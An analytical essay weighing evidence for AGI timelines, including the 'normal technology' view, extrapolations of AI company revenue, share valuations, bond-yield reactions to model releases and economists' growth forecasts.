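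Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AGI is a milestone. In *At a glance*, a guide to their own essays, they summarize a May 2025 post as arguing that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project, which clearly worked and had immediate effects. People would disagree about whether a given system qualified as AGI, they argue, and its effects would not be immediate because firms would still have to build products, train staff and win over regulators. The target would also move, because tasks lose much of their economic value once machines do them cheaply, and people shift to other work. By July 2026 Narayanan was willing to agree that AGI had already arrived in the sense that existing models could eventually transform the economy without further improvement, though he still expected this to take a couple of decades.

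Most of this argument is about transformative AI rather than AGI. If a company built AGI next year, but hospitals, courts and banks took 30 years to make full use of it, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy and the people with the shortest timelines would be right about AGI.

One part of their case does bear on when AGI might arrive. They think AI will often have to learn from real-world experience, much of which nobody has written down, and that this limits how fast AI itself can improve. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra sums up the difficulty, which is that developers must wait for their systems to fail in real use, and people may not want to be the guinea pigs. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the essay, mentions a way around this. An AI that became superhuman at coding might pick up general skills, such as planning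 and managing long projects, and then need much less practice in other fields. We would have to study the models to find out whether skills transfer that well, because the history of electricity and this year's sales don't show it.

The two sides also disagree less than their reputations suggest. Kapoor and others co-wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. They agreed that AI will mostly behave like a normal technology before any strong form of AGI arrives. If both sides expect an ordinary-looking boom first, the boom gives little reason to prefer one side's view of what comes afterwards.

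### Could AI outgrow the comparison?

In May 2026, You argued that Anthropic's growth had already ruled out the idea that LLMs were simply the next big technology after the internet and the smartphone. Anthropic had just tripled its run rate in a single quarter, a pace that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year. He did not expect that pace to last and said it would be "stupid" to project it over the rest of the year. But he wrote that LLMs would become much bigger than the internet and the smartphone unless something like an enormous catastrophe or a worldwide moratorium on AI intervened. He found Anthropic's growth "strongly suggestive" that transformative AI was imminent, but not proof of it.

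Growth has since slowed, as he expected. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly approaching $45 billion in early May and reached about $81 billion at the end of October, slightly more than threefold growth at an annual rate. That is still extraordinary for a company of that size, but "ruled out" seems too strong for an industry that is an eighth the size of the ones it is supposed to overtake.

Even if You is right about how big the AI industry will get, an industry can become bigger than the internet without its product becoming general. If 500 million office workers each used $3,000 worth of AI a year, the industry would take in $1.5 trillion, and every one of those workers might still be needed. You's revenue argument is a good reason to expect LLMs to matter a great deal but a much weaker reason to expect them to do everything, so his caution about transformative AI is well placed.

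Another reply is that AI could in principle do all the work that people do, so its market has no limit like the one phone makers face. They run out of new customers once everybody has a phone, and no improvement to a phone will let it do a lawyer's job. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, goes further and says that AGI is already here because every earlier landmark in AI had one particular purpose, while language models turned out to be useful for a vast range of things.

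Language models do have a wider range than XCON, which weakens the comparison. Digital's engineers had to write new rules for every new task, whereas the same language model can draft a contract and debug a program. But a system can be useful for a vast range of tasks and still be unable to finish most of them without help. AGI in the ordinary sense is a much higher standard than Sloan's. The claim that AI could in principle meet it was as true in 1985, when the best-known commercial AI checked orders for missing cables, as it is today, so it does not show when AGI might arrive.

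Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have also objected to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that change can come slowly and still differ in kind from anything before it. Another objection, raised in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, is that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which chief executives hand many of their decisions to AI, already sounds very close to AGI. One reply is that a collection of narrow but very capable tools might be enough to bring about that future. If so, even an economy that depends on AI for many important decisions would not prove that anyone had built a general system.

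Earlier booms are weaker evidence for long AGI timelines than they seem. The internet and the smartphone could never have become AGI, so their failure to do so is almost no evidence about a technology that might. Expert systems are a better precedent because their makers were at least trying to reproduce human expertise. But they are nearly the only such precedent, and they failed to spread because people had to write every rule by hand, which LLMs do not require. These cases do refute the assumption that AI must be general, or nearly so, to earn enormous sums. The expert system XCON shows that narrow AI can be worth paying for, and advertising shows how large the sums can get.

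Click prediction never became general, but the advertising business it served helped pay for a technology that was much more general. Google could afford to fund a great deal of research, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that today's language models use. The present boom could also bring AGI closer through the research it pays for, even if most of what customers are buying turns out to be narrow.

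## Can revenue growth be extrapolated to AGI?

Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, has made the most explicit attempt to turn AI sales into a date for AGI. He put it forward in 2026 as an argument he takes seriously, while doubting one of its premises himself. It runs like this:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and it may keep growing at that rate.
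2. The leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

If revenue starts at $10 billion and grows tenfold a year, the number of years it takes to reach a threshold *R\** is

$$t = \log_{10}\left(\frac{R^*}{\$10 \text{ billion}}\right)$$

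A tenfold error in the threshold therefore moves the date by only one year. Larsen can be unsure of the threshold by a factor of a hundred and still get a two-year window, but only because he assumes such fast growth. If revenue tripled each year instead, the same thresholds would give a window from early 2028 to spring 2032.

Larsen also uses "AGI" in a slightly unusual sense, to mean the point at which AI research would slow down more if companies lost their AI systems than if they lost their human staff, though he thinks his argument works for any reasonable definition. A system could pass that test without being general.

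He likes revenue as a yardstick because it measures effects in the real world, whereas it is hard to guess what benchmark score would amount to AGI. Schubert argued similarly in May 2026 that revenue is the evidence that depends least on theory. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, by contrast, estimated the computing power that transformative AI would need from comparisons with the human brain. Its dates varied by decades, depending on whether it used one person's lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution. Schubert prefers direct tests of what AI can do, but these tend to use unusually tidy problems. Revenue records what people pay, and he doubts that people who use AI every day are badly wrong about its value.

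Schubert calls revenue extrapolations arguably the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within ten years. He argues that anyone who expects very long timelines has to explain why growth will slow dramatically. Yarrow Bouchard objected that a trend doesn't justify a forecast without an explanation of its cause, since extrapolating an accelerating car's speed far enough would predict that it exceeds the speed of light.

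Bouchard went too far in calling such extrapolation "mysticism", because AI revenue grew as a result of better models and more people using them for more things. But Bouchard is right that the chart cannot show how long those causes will last. Sales figures involve very little theory, but forecasting AGI from them requires a theory of why growth will continue and another of how much revenue corresponds to AGI.

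### Can revenue keep growing tenfold a year?

Anthropic was ahead of Larsen's trend at the end of October 2026. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have put its run rate at about $68 billion by then, and Ehsan reported a run rate of about $81 billion for that date. But growth has slowed since July, and Anthropic would have to grow more than twelvefold in 14 months to reach $1 trillion on schedule at the end of 2027.

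Larsen thought revenue growth would probably slow, though he could imagine it continuing until AGI. Computing power is one reason to expect a slowdown. An AI company's revenue depends on how much computing power it has, what share of it serves customers, and how much money each unit serving customers brings in. In the past, Anthropic could grow by moving more of its computing power to customers, but that source of growth ends once all of it serves customers.

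A reply to Larsen estimated that Anthropic's computing power would only about triple in 2027 and again in 2028. If the share used to serve customers stayed the same, tenfold annual revenue growth would require revenue per unit of computing power to rise by a factor of 10/3 each year, or about elevenfold over the two years. In *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, the investor Tunguz (2026) relays an estimate that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, while each megawatt costs roughly $10 million to $15 million. An elevenfold rise would bring revenue to $550 million per megawatt.

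This could happen, because newer models can get much more work out of the same chip. But if a chip completes ten times as many tasks and the price of each task falls tenfold, the chip earns no more than before. Revenue per chip rises only if the company keeps part of the gain, and rivals would have a strong incentive to undercut anyone earning $550 million from $15 million worth of computing. Still, the person who raised this objection was surprised when Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so the limit may be less strict than it seems.

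Companies also tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger. In the discussion of Schubert's essay, Josh You quoted a rule of thumb, drawn from fast-growing software companies with more than $50 million in sales, that the growth rate drops by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* cites a search by Epoch AI that found only seven American companies in fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within a decade.

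Anthropic's run rate covered most of that distance in ten months, so past companies are a poor guide to exactly when AI companies will slow down, or to how large they could become. No company has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so a forecaster who relied only on past companies would conclude that AI companies never will, no matter what their models could do.

A few companies have grown at roughly Anthropic's pace, and their surges ended abruptly. During the Covid pandemic, Zoom doubled its revenue in one quarter, from a run rate of more than $1 billion. Moderna, which made a Covid vaccine, multiplied its revenue by about two and a half in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of about $7 billion. Its yearly sales fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to less than $7 billion in 2023.

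Defenders of Larsen's trend reply that the pandemic created huge temporary demand for both products, whereas Anthropic grew by making its product better. They have a point, but a better product can also produce a surge that doesn't repeat. Nvidia looks like a more encouraging precedent because it was still doubling its sales each year after reaching a run rate of $100 billion, but it mostly sells chips for AI, so it is part of the same boom.

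You and Bye suggest thinking of revenue growth as a stack of S-curves. When models become good enough for a valuable use, such as writing software with little supervision, sales rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off as most of the likely customers sign up. If a larger wave of sales begins before the last one levels off, total revenue can look like a smooth exponential for years. The next wave might come from AI that can carry out large projects or do office work in general. Several waves in a row are some reason to expect another, but whether it comes depends on what future models can do, which is what the revenue trend was supposed to help us forecast.

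### How much would a company with AGI earn?

A very large company can reach the bottom of Larsen's range, $100 billion, without being close to building AGI. Toyota sells about $330 billion worth of goods a year and Walmart about $700 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Walmart mostly resells other firms' products and would grow mainly by taking customers from other shops, while AI companies are selling something newer.

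Even so, AI could earn far more than $100 billion without much further progress. You and Bye consider a scenario in which the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passes $300 billion in the year to August 2027 and the models also improve quickly, but then all progress in capability stops. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more people took up the existing models.

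Larsen had a different reason for starting at $100 billion. He thought AGI in 2026 was unlikely, so he began the range at about the level Anthropic would reach at the end of that year. The lower threshold is therefore based on his belief about the date of AGI, and converting it back into a date adds no information.

Larsen's argument for the upper threshold is that if one company earned about a tenth of current world output, the whole AI industry would probably be earning 50% to 100% of it, which would be hard without AGI. The jump from a tenth to at least a half seems too large. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, when Anthropic's share was about a third. If the leading company still had that share when its revenue reached $10 trillion, the industry would be earning about $30 trillion, somewhat more than a quarter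 of world output.

An AI might be able to earn that enormous sum while lacking some major human skill. There is a good reason to think it would need broad ability, since it could sell only to the industries, or for the jobs, that didn't require the missing skill, but those might be enough. One participant in the discussion guessed that the world already spends something like $10 trillion a year on engineering, medical advice, legal work and similar expertise. An AI that outperformed 99.9% of people in such fields could capture a lot of that spending, especially if it had no competitors, even if it remained bad at manual work, comedy or improving AI. The same participant thought that something only slightly better than today's AI might reach that level of revenue after another decade of adoption.

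Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible and suggested limiting the argument to the next few years. He argued that if OpenAI or Anthropic reached $10 trillion by 2029, slightly improved versions of current models could not explain it. There would have been too little time to build products around them, transform every industry and outcompete the established firms. An AI that could step directly into any human professional's job would need much less of that preparation.

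This claim is much stronger than Larsen's original premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion supports it further. If firms normally need decades to reorganise around a new technology, $10 trillion in revenue by 2029 would be very hard to explain without AI that fits into existing jobs. But slow diffusion also makes it less likely that anyone will earn that much by then.

### Is the argument circular?

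If revenue could reach the threshold in time only with AGI, it is fair to ask why we should expect revenue to reach it. One critic compared Larsen's argument to reasoning that because a puppy has doubled in size in the past few weeks, he will soon be bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. In the critic's analogy, only a mutant super-puppy could grow that big, so the puppy must be a mutant super-puppy.

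Larsen replied that we have excellent reasons to expect puppies to stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy. The critic accepted this but had a narrower complaint. If only AGI could bring in $10 trillion by the end of 2028, every future that contains the revenue also contains AGI. Let *A* be the arrival of AGI by then and *B* the arrival of the revenue. Since *B* cannot happen without *A*,

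$$P(B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in time, that revenue would then have an even chance of reaching $10 trillion by the deadline, and that it couldn't reach that level without AGI. That person must give the revenue a 5% chance. Extending the trend line to 2028 gives them no reason to raise the 10%, because anyone who doubts that AGI is near already doubts that the line will continue. Another participant pointed out that "no AGI means the trend breaks" is logically equivalent to "no break in the trend means AGI", so someone who already accepts the first statement learns nothing from the second.

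A defender of the argument answered that it was really about how fast AI is improving, as measured by revenue. Without the word "AGI", the argument is that at current growth rates Claude will take over huge parts of the economy within a couple of years. The critic was happy with that version.

The revised argument isn't circular, because we can establish Anthropic's past sales without assuming anything about AGI. Those sales may well make further rapid growth more likely, but that evidence has to outweigh the usual tendency of growth to slow. The observation that only AGI could produce $10 trillion gives no reason to expect the $10 trillion.

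### Three projections from $105 billion

The projected date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project started from about $20 billion for the frontier AI companies and assumed revenue would grow 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Starting instead from the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August 2026, the same growth rate brings the date forward only to the middle of 2031. The group admitted that the method was somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, but still gave the result some weight because AI might be an exception.

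Projections from $105 billion give very different dates depending on the assumed growth rate. At tenfold growth a year, Larsen's rate, the two companies' combined revenue would pass $1 trillion in 2027 and roughly equal current world output in 2029. At threefold growth, it would take about six years to reach world output, as You and Bye calculate. They call this a very naive calculation and do not offer it as a forecast, but they point out that either growth slows within those six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

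The remaining projection also begins with threefold growth, which is an increase of 200% a year, but the percentage growth rate falls by a third each time revenue doubles. This is the gentler end of the rule of thumb You quoted. Here *R* is revenue and *R*₀ is the initial $105 billion:

$$g(R) = 200\% \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{\log_2(R/R_0)}$$

A tenfold rise in revenue is about 3.3 doublings, so by then annual growth is about 52%. At a hundred times the initial revenue, growth is about 14%.

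| Projection | Reaches $1.05 trillion | Reaches $10.5 trillion | Reaches $105 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | August 2027 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Threefold a year | autumn 2028 | autumn 2030 | late 2032 |
| Threefold at first, then slowing | early 2030 | about 2040 | late 2070s |

After one year, steady threefold growth gives $315 billion and the slowing version gives about $264 billion. The companies count their sales so differently that a forecaster could easily mistake one for the other, yet the two projections reach $10.5 trillion about ten years apart. The slowing projection is roughly the path revenue might take if AI not much better than today's came to earn $10 trillion through diffusion. On a more pessimistic reading of the rule, the growth rate would halve with each doubling of revenue, falling to only 20% at ten times the initial revenue and 2% at a hundred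 times.

By the end of October 2026 the combined run rate was about $131 billion. It would have been about $187 billion with tenfold growth, $138 billion with steady threefold growth and $136 billion with the slowing version. Three months of data are not enough to tell which of the slower paths is more accurate, but they are already hard to reconcile with tenfold growth for the two companies together.

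### Linking revenue to ability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a more careful revenue method to its forecasting model. Instead of projecting revenue directly over time, the group related the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer to the ability of its models, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If *E*₀ and *R*₀ are the current score and revenue, the revenue at a later score *E* would be

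$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(E - E_0)/15}$$

The forecasters then guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, a system it would rather keep than its human programmers. They work backwards through the formula to find the ECI score at which this should happen, and use the rest of the model to estimate when AI will reach that score.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns $65 billion with a model that scores 161, and that we expect it to earn $650 billion when it gets an Automated Coder. If revenue rose tenfold with every 15 points, as it has in the past, the company would reach $650 billion at a score of 176. That would take one year at 15 points a year, which the group took as the current pace. If revenue rose only sixfold with every 15 points, the required score would be about 180, and the Automated Coder would arrive about three months later.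 The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and their median estimate of its current pace is five- to sevenfold a year rather than tenfold.

Unlike a simple trend line, this method can account for slower data centre construction, which would delay the predicted date, and for AI that speeds up AI research, which would bring it forward. But the formula omits a company's profit margins and how much computing power it devotes to customers, both of which also affect revenue. Nobody knows whether the relationship will stay exponential.

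Readers of the AI Futures Project's forecast raised some of the same worries. One suggested that competition between labs with similar models could hold down revenue while ability kept rising. Another thought that pilot projects and supplier-financed deals could raise revenue without any gain in ability. Revenue had already failed to track ability in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's sales were flat.

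The group gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. A reader quoted a weight of 49.9% for it in Kokotajlo's forecast, which leaves about half for revenue and the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Uplift is harder to measure than either, but it is easier to estimate how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median guess was a twentyfold speed-up. He could base that estimate on what programmers do, but replacing a company's programmers doesn't determine how much its customers will be paying at the time. The length of coding tasks is also a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

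All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the AI Futures Project. The group took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust, and Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out the results, became somewhat more confident. The forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of a simpler uplift model before choosing his own uplift estimates.

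The agreement among the three dates is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the level of ability an Automated Coder needs. The same model then turns each estimate into a date, using the same assumptions about computing power and research progress, so a mistake in those assumptions would shift all three dates together. The dates are also for an Automated Coder, not for AGI.

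## Do financial markets and growth figures show AGI approaching?

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and by the end of the first day's trading investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion. Such a valuation is not necessarily a forecast of AGI, though it does reflect expectations about the future. Sales figures record what customers pay now, whereas a share price depends on everything investors expect a company to earn in future, and they lose money when they guess wrong.

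But profits from ordinary software could justify it. If a company's profit will grow steadily, a standard formula for its value is

$$V = \frac{\Pi}{d - k}$$

where Π is next year's profit, *d* is the yearly return investors require and *k* is the growth rate of profit. With a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, a company is worth 25 times next year's profit. A value of $1.75 trillion then takes $70 billion of profit. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. If Anthropic earned nothing for five years, it would need a profit of about $103 billion in the sixth. Keeping 30% of its sales as profit, it would have to sell a little over four times its October 2026 run rate. That is ambitious, but a company could plausibly get there with coding agents and office assistants that people still have to supervise.

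Investors with very different beliefs could also pay the same price. Some may be sure of those ordinary profits. Others may think Anthropic has a 10% chance of building AGI and keeping the proceeds, which would make it worth $17.5 trillion, and that it will otherwise be worthless. Both groups would value the company at $1.75 trillion. Neither valuation implies a date for AGI, since the formula adds up profits from every future year. AGI could also arrive soon and disappoint shareholders, if rivals built it too or a government took control of it. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is equally ambiguous evidence of how near AGI is.

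Companies' capital investment may be better evidence than their share prices, because a half-finished data centre is much harder to sell than a share. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless they can expect profits to grow to match. They calculate that a boom big enough to justify the investment would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. Managers therefore seem to expect a lot from AI, but a 2.7-fold gain in one sector is far less than we would expect from a machine that could do everyone's job.

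### Would interest rates rise before AGI?

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test that doesn't depend on which companies win. They published it first as an online essay and then as a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It uses the real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation. In its simplest form,

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

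where *r* is the real rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be rich later have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real rate from 3% to 11%.

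Fear of extinction also raises real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A perceived 3% yearly chance of extinction would add about three percentage points. Rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or it would come far sooner than investors expected.

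The test is much better at detecting certainty than at detecting a serious possibility. In one scenario, consumption grows by 2% a year for ten years and then by 10% a year for twenty. Under the same assumptions about impatience and the value of money, an investor who was certain of this scenario would require a return of about 8.3% a year on a thirty-year bond. An investor who gave it a 25% chance, and otherwise expected steady 2% growth, would require about 3.7%, and one who ruled it out would require 3%. The last two figures are close because the bond's payout is worth very little to people who have become rich, so its price depends mainly on the scenario in which growth stays at 2%.

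At the end of 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.6% a year above inflation, about a percentage point more than in early 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their essay. Yields this low are hard to reconcile with a general belief that growth is about to explode, but investors could still think an explosion has a sizeable chance of happening. The rise since 2023 is somewhat larger than the 0.7 percentage points that a 25% chance adds in this example, but heavier government borrowing and tighter central bank policy could also have caused it.

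### Bond yields around new models

A more direct approach is to look at how bond prices change when news about AI arrives. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because share prices can change either when investors expect different profits or when they value future money differently. The payments on a safe bond are fixed, so a change in its price mostly reflects a change in how investors value future money.

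The study tracked bond yields from 30 trading days before each model release to 30 trading days after. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Plenty of other news moves bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the pattern. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured the change in yields around those dates. For bonds of five years or longer, yields fell as much as they had around the real releases, within 15 trading days either side, in about 1% of the sets or fewer. But they had tested many kinds of bond, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large fall by chance. After they corrected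 for this, the probability was about 4% for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. A different test, which shifted the bond data in time instead of inventing release dates, gave 8% and 15%. These results are respectable but not overwhelming evidence that the fall in yields around releases wasn't due to chance.

Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to judge whether each release was a sign of faster AI progress. The typical forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13 others. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier. In the 2025 version of the paper, they had already found falling yields around releases from 2023 and 2024, and the pattern held when they added another year of data.

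The simple interest-rate test predicts that yields will rise if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth, but on average they fell. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with *γ* equal to 2, the average fall would mean either that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or that they lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or an economy so abundant that money no longer matters. The growth explanation is hard to believe because thirty such reductions, if they lasted, would take about 1.5 percentage points off expected growth, which is most of the American economy's normal growth.

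Economists have offered other explanations for falling yields. AI's gains may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of what they get, and their extra saving would push yields down. Workers who worry about losing their income might save more too. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author suggest that falling yields may be consistent with optimism about AI, because AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower return.

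Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This could be because investors expect a few owners to keep the gains from closed models and many people to share the gains from open ones, but nobody has established this.

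Investors seem to treat new models as important to the whole economy. But if good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates are poor evidence that investors think transformative AI is far away.

### Investors may be wrong, or unable to act

Even a clear signal from the bond market would only show what investors think. Investors are quite good at pricing recurring events, such as recessions and changes in central bank policy, because those who misjudge them lose money and learn, but they have had no such practice with AGI.

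Investors who did foresee AGI might also have trouble betting on it. A fund could sell borrowed long-term bonds and profit if interest rates rose. But it would have to keep paying to hold that position until other investors agreed, and its clients might leave after two years of losses. The winnings would be useless if AGI then killed everyone, and would hardly matter if it made everyone rich. A household could try to borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks lend against a borrower's income and property and wouldn't count wealth the borrower expected AGI to bring.

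People may not behave as the formula assumes, either. Someone who fears extinction may still save, because money will matter only if the fear is mistaken. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect to afford ten times as many dinners in 2040 have little reason to save, but if they expect to be able to buy ten extra years of healthy life, they have an excellent reason to save, which would push interest rates down.

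### Moll and Imas: a capabilities explosion with 4–5% growth

The interest-rate test also assumes that powerful AI would make the economy grow extremely fast. Many people at AI companies expect it to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) disagree in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, although they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, but they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

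They recommend thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual American rate. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

Moll and Imas accept that such growth is possible in theory. In ordinary growth models, adding more machines to the same number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and in the simplest version

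$$\text{growth} = sA - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and *δ* is the share of machines that wear out each year. If people reinvest 30% of output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents a year and 5% wear out, the economy grows by 10% a year for as long as this continues.

Moll and Imas argue that real economies would have to satisfy five assumptions at once for growth to explode.

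*Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.* The speed matters a great deal even if everyone agrees about what AI can do. In a 2025 simulation, Epoch AI found that growth might exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on timing. If AI does a share *β* of all tasks at almost no cost, and people move to the tasks that remain, total output rises by a factor of

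$$(1 - \beta)^{\frac{1}{\theta} - 1}$$

Here *θ* is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more each task limits the gains from the others. With Epoch AI's default of −0.65 and 30% of tasks automated, output becomes about 2.5 times as large. With the same AI, the economy grows by about 20% a year if firms automate those tasks over five years, but by less than 5% a year if they take twenty.

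AI would raise economic growth much more if people kept spending heavily on the things it automates, but people often spend a smaller share of their income on something when it becomes very cheap. Suppose AI raises the output of automated goods by 30% a year while everything else grows by 1%. If automated goods make up half of all spending, the economy grows by 15.5%. If their share shrinks to a tenth, it grows by only 3.9%. The rest of the spending would go to whatever still needs people or scarce materials. Some would pay for jobs that AI can only partly do. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* calls these "messy jobs" and argues that automating most of a job's tasks need not eliminate the job. Some would pay for goods and services that people value because a human provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects these to take up a growing share of spending.

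Much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers comes from different assumptions about how long the economy will need human labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a chain whose weakest links hold back the rest: AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still take years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their preliminary figures, in which AI raises output by only about 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. By contrast, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* presents an estimate that the economy would double roughly every year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. That estimate assumes free labour, including robots, whereas Jones and Tonetti examine how long the economy will still need people for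 some tasks.

*Firms invest in producing more when they expect someone to buy the output.* If AI took most jobs, displaced workers might be unable to buy much, and the owners of the machines might already have all they wanted. Companies would then have little reason to build more. According to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, Imas has written that output is unlikely to fall, but he takes seriously the chance that high unemployment would slow growth.

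*AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.* An AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Repeated failures of banks or power networks could cancel out some of the gains and might lead governments to restrict the technology.

AI could make technology improve explosively by automating research and development. This is the most promising route to very high growth, but cheaper computing alone has not produced such growth. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Those computers did not do research by themselves, though, so if AI can, their history is much weaker evidence against explosive growth.

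Explosive growth looks improbable if it requires all five assumptions to hold. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all five would be only 17%. But the assumptions are probably not independent, because an AI that could automate research might also speed up automation elsewhere and repair software flaws before criminals found them. Growth also doesn't have to be explosive in every sector at once. Moll and Imas make a good case that double-digit growth needs more than capable AI, but they are less convincing when they argue that it is extremely unlikely.

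In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side if they think the chance of this is above 20%. Their threshold should arguably be higher, since they would collect their winnings in a world where money was worth less to them.

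*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers and outside economists, also models the years to 2030. Growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario, where it rises to 15%. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

### What economists expect after rapid progress

Most economists agree more with Moll than with Amodei. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. The typical forecast was 2.5% annual growth, slightly above official projections.

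The researchers then asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a scenario close to AGI that goes beyond it in physical abilities. The median economist still projected growth of only 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, twenty years after AI had overtaken most human abilities. The AI experts projected 3.7% and 5.3%, as Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* notes, so even they did not expect double-digit growth. The economists gave this scenario only about a 14% chance, but their growth forecasts for it assumed it would happen.

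The economists' forecasts are less modest than they sound. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they expected total factor productivity in the same scenario to grow by 2.5% a year in 2050, faster than the 1.89% that Robert Gordon estimated for 1920 to 1970. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, which would reduce total output.

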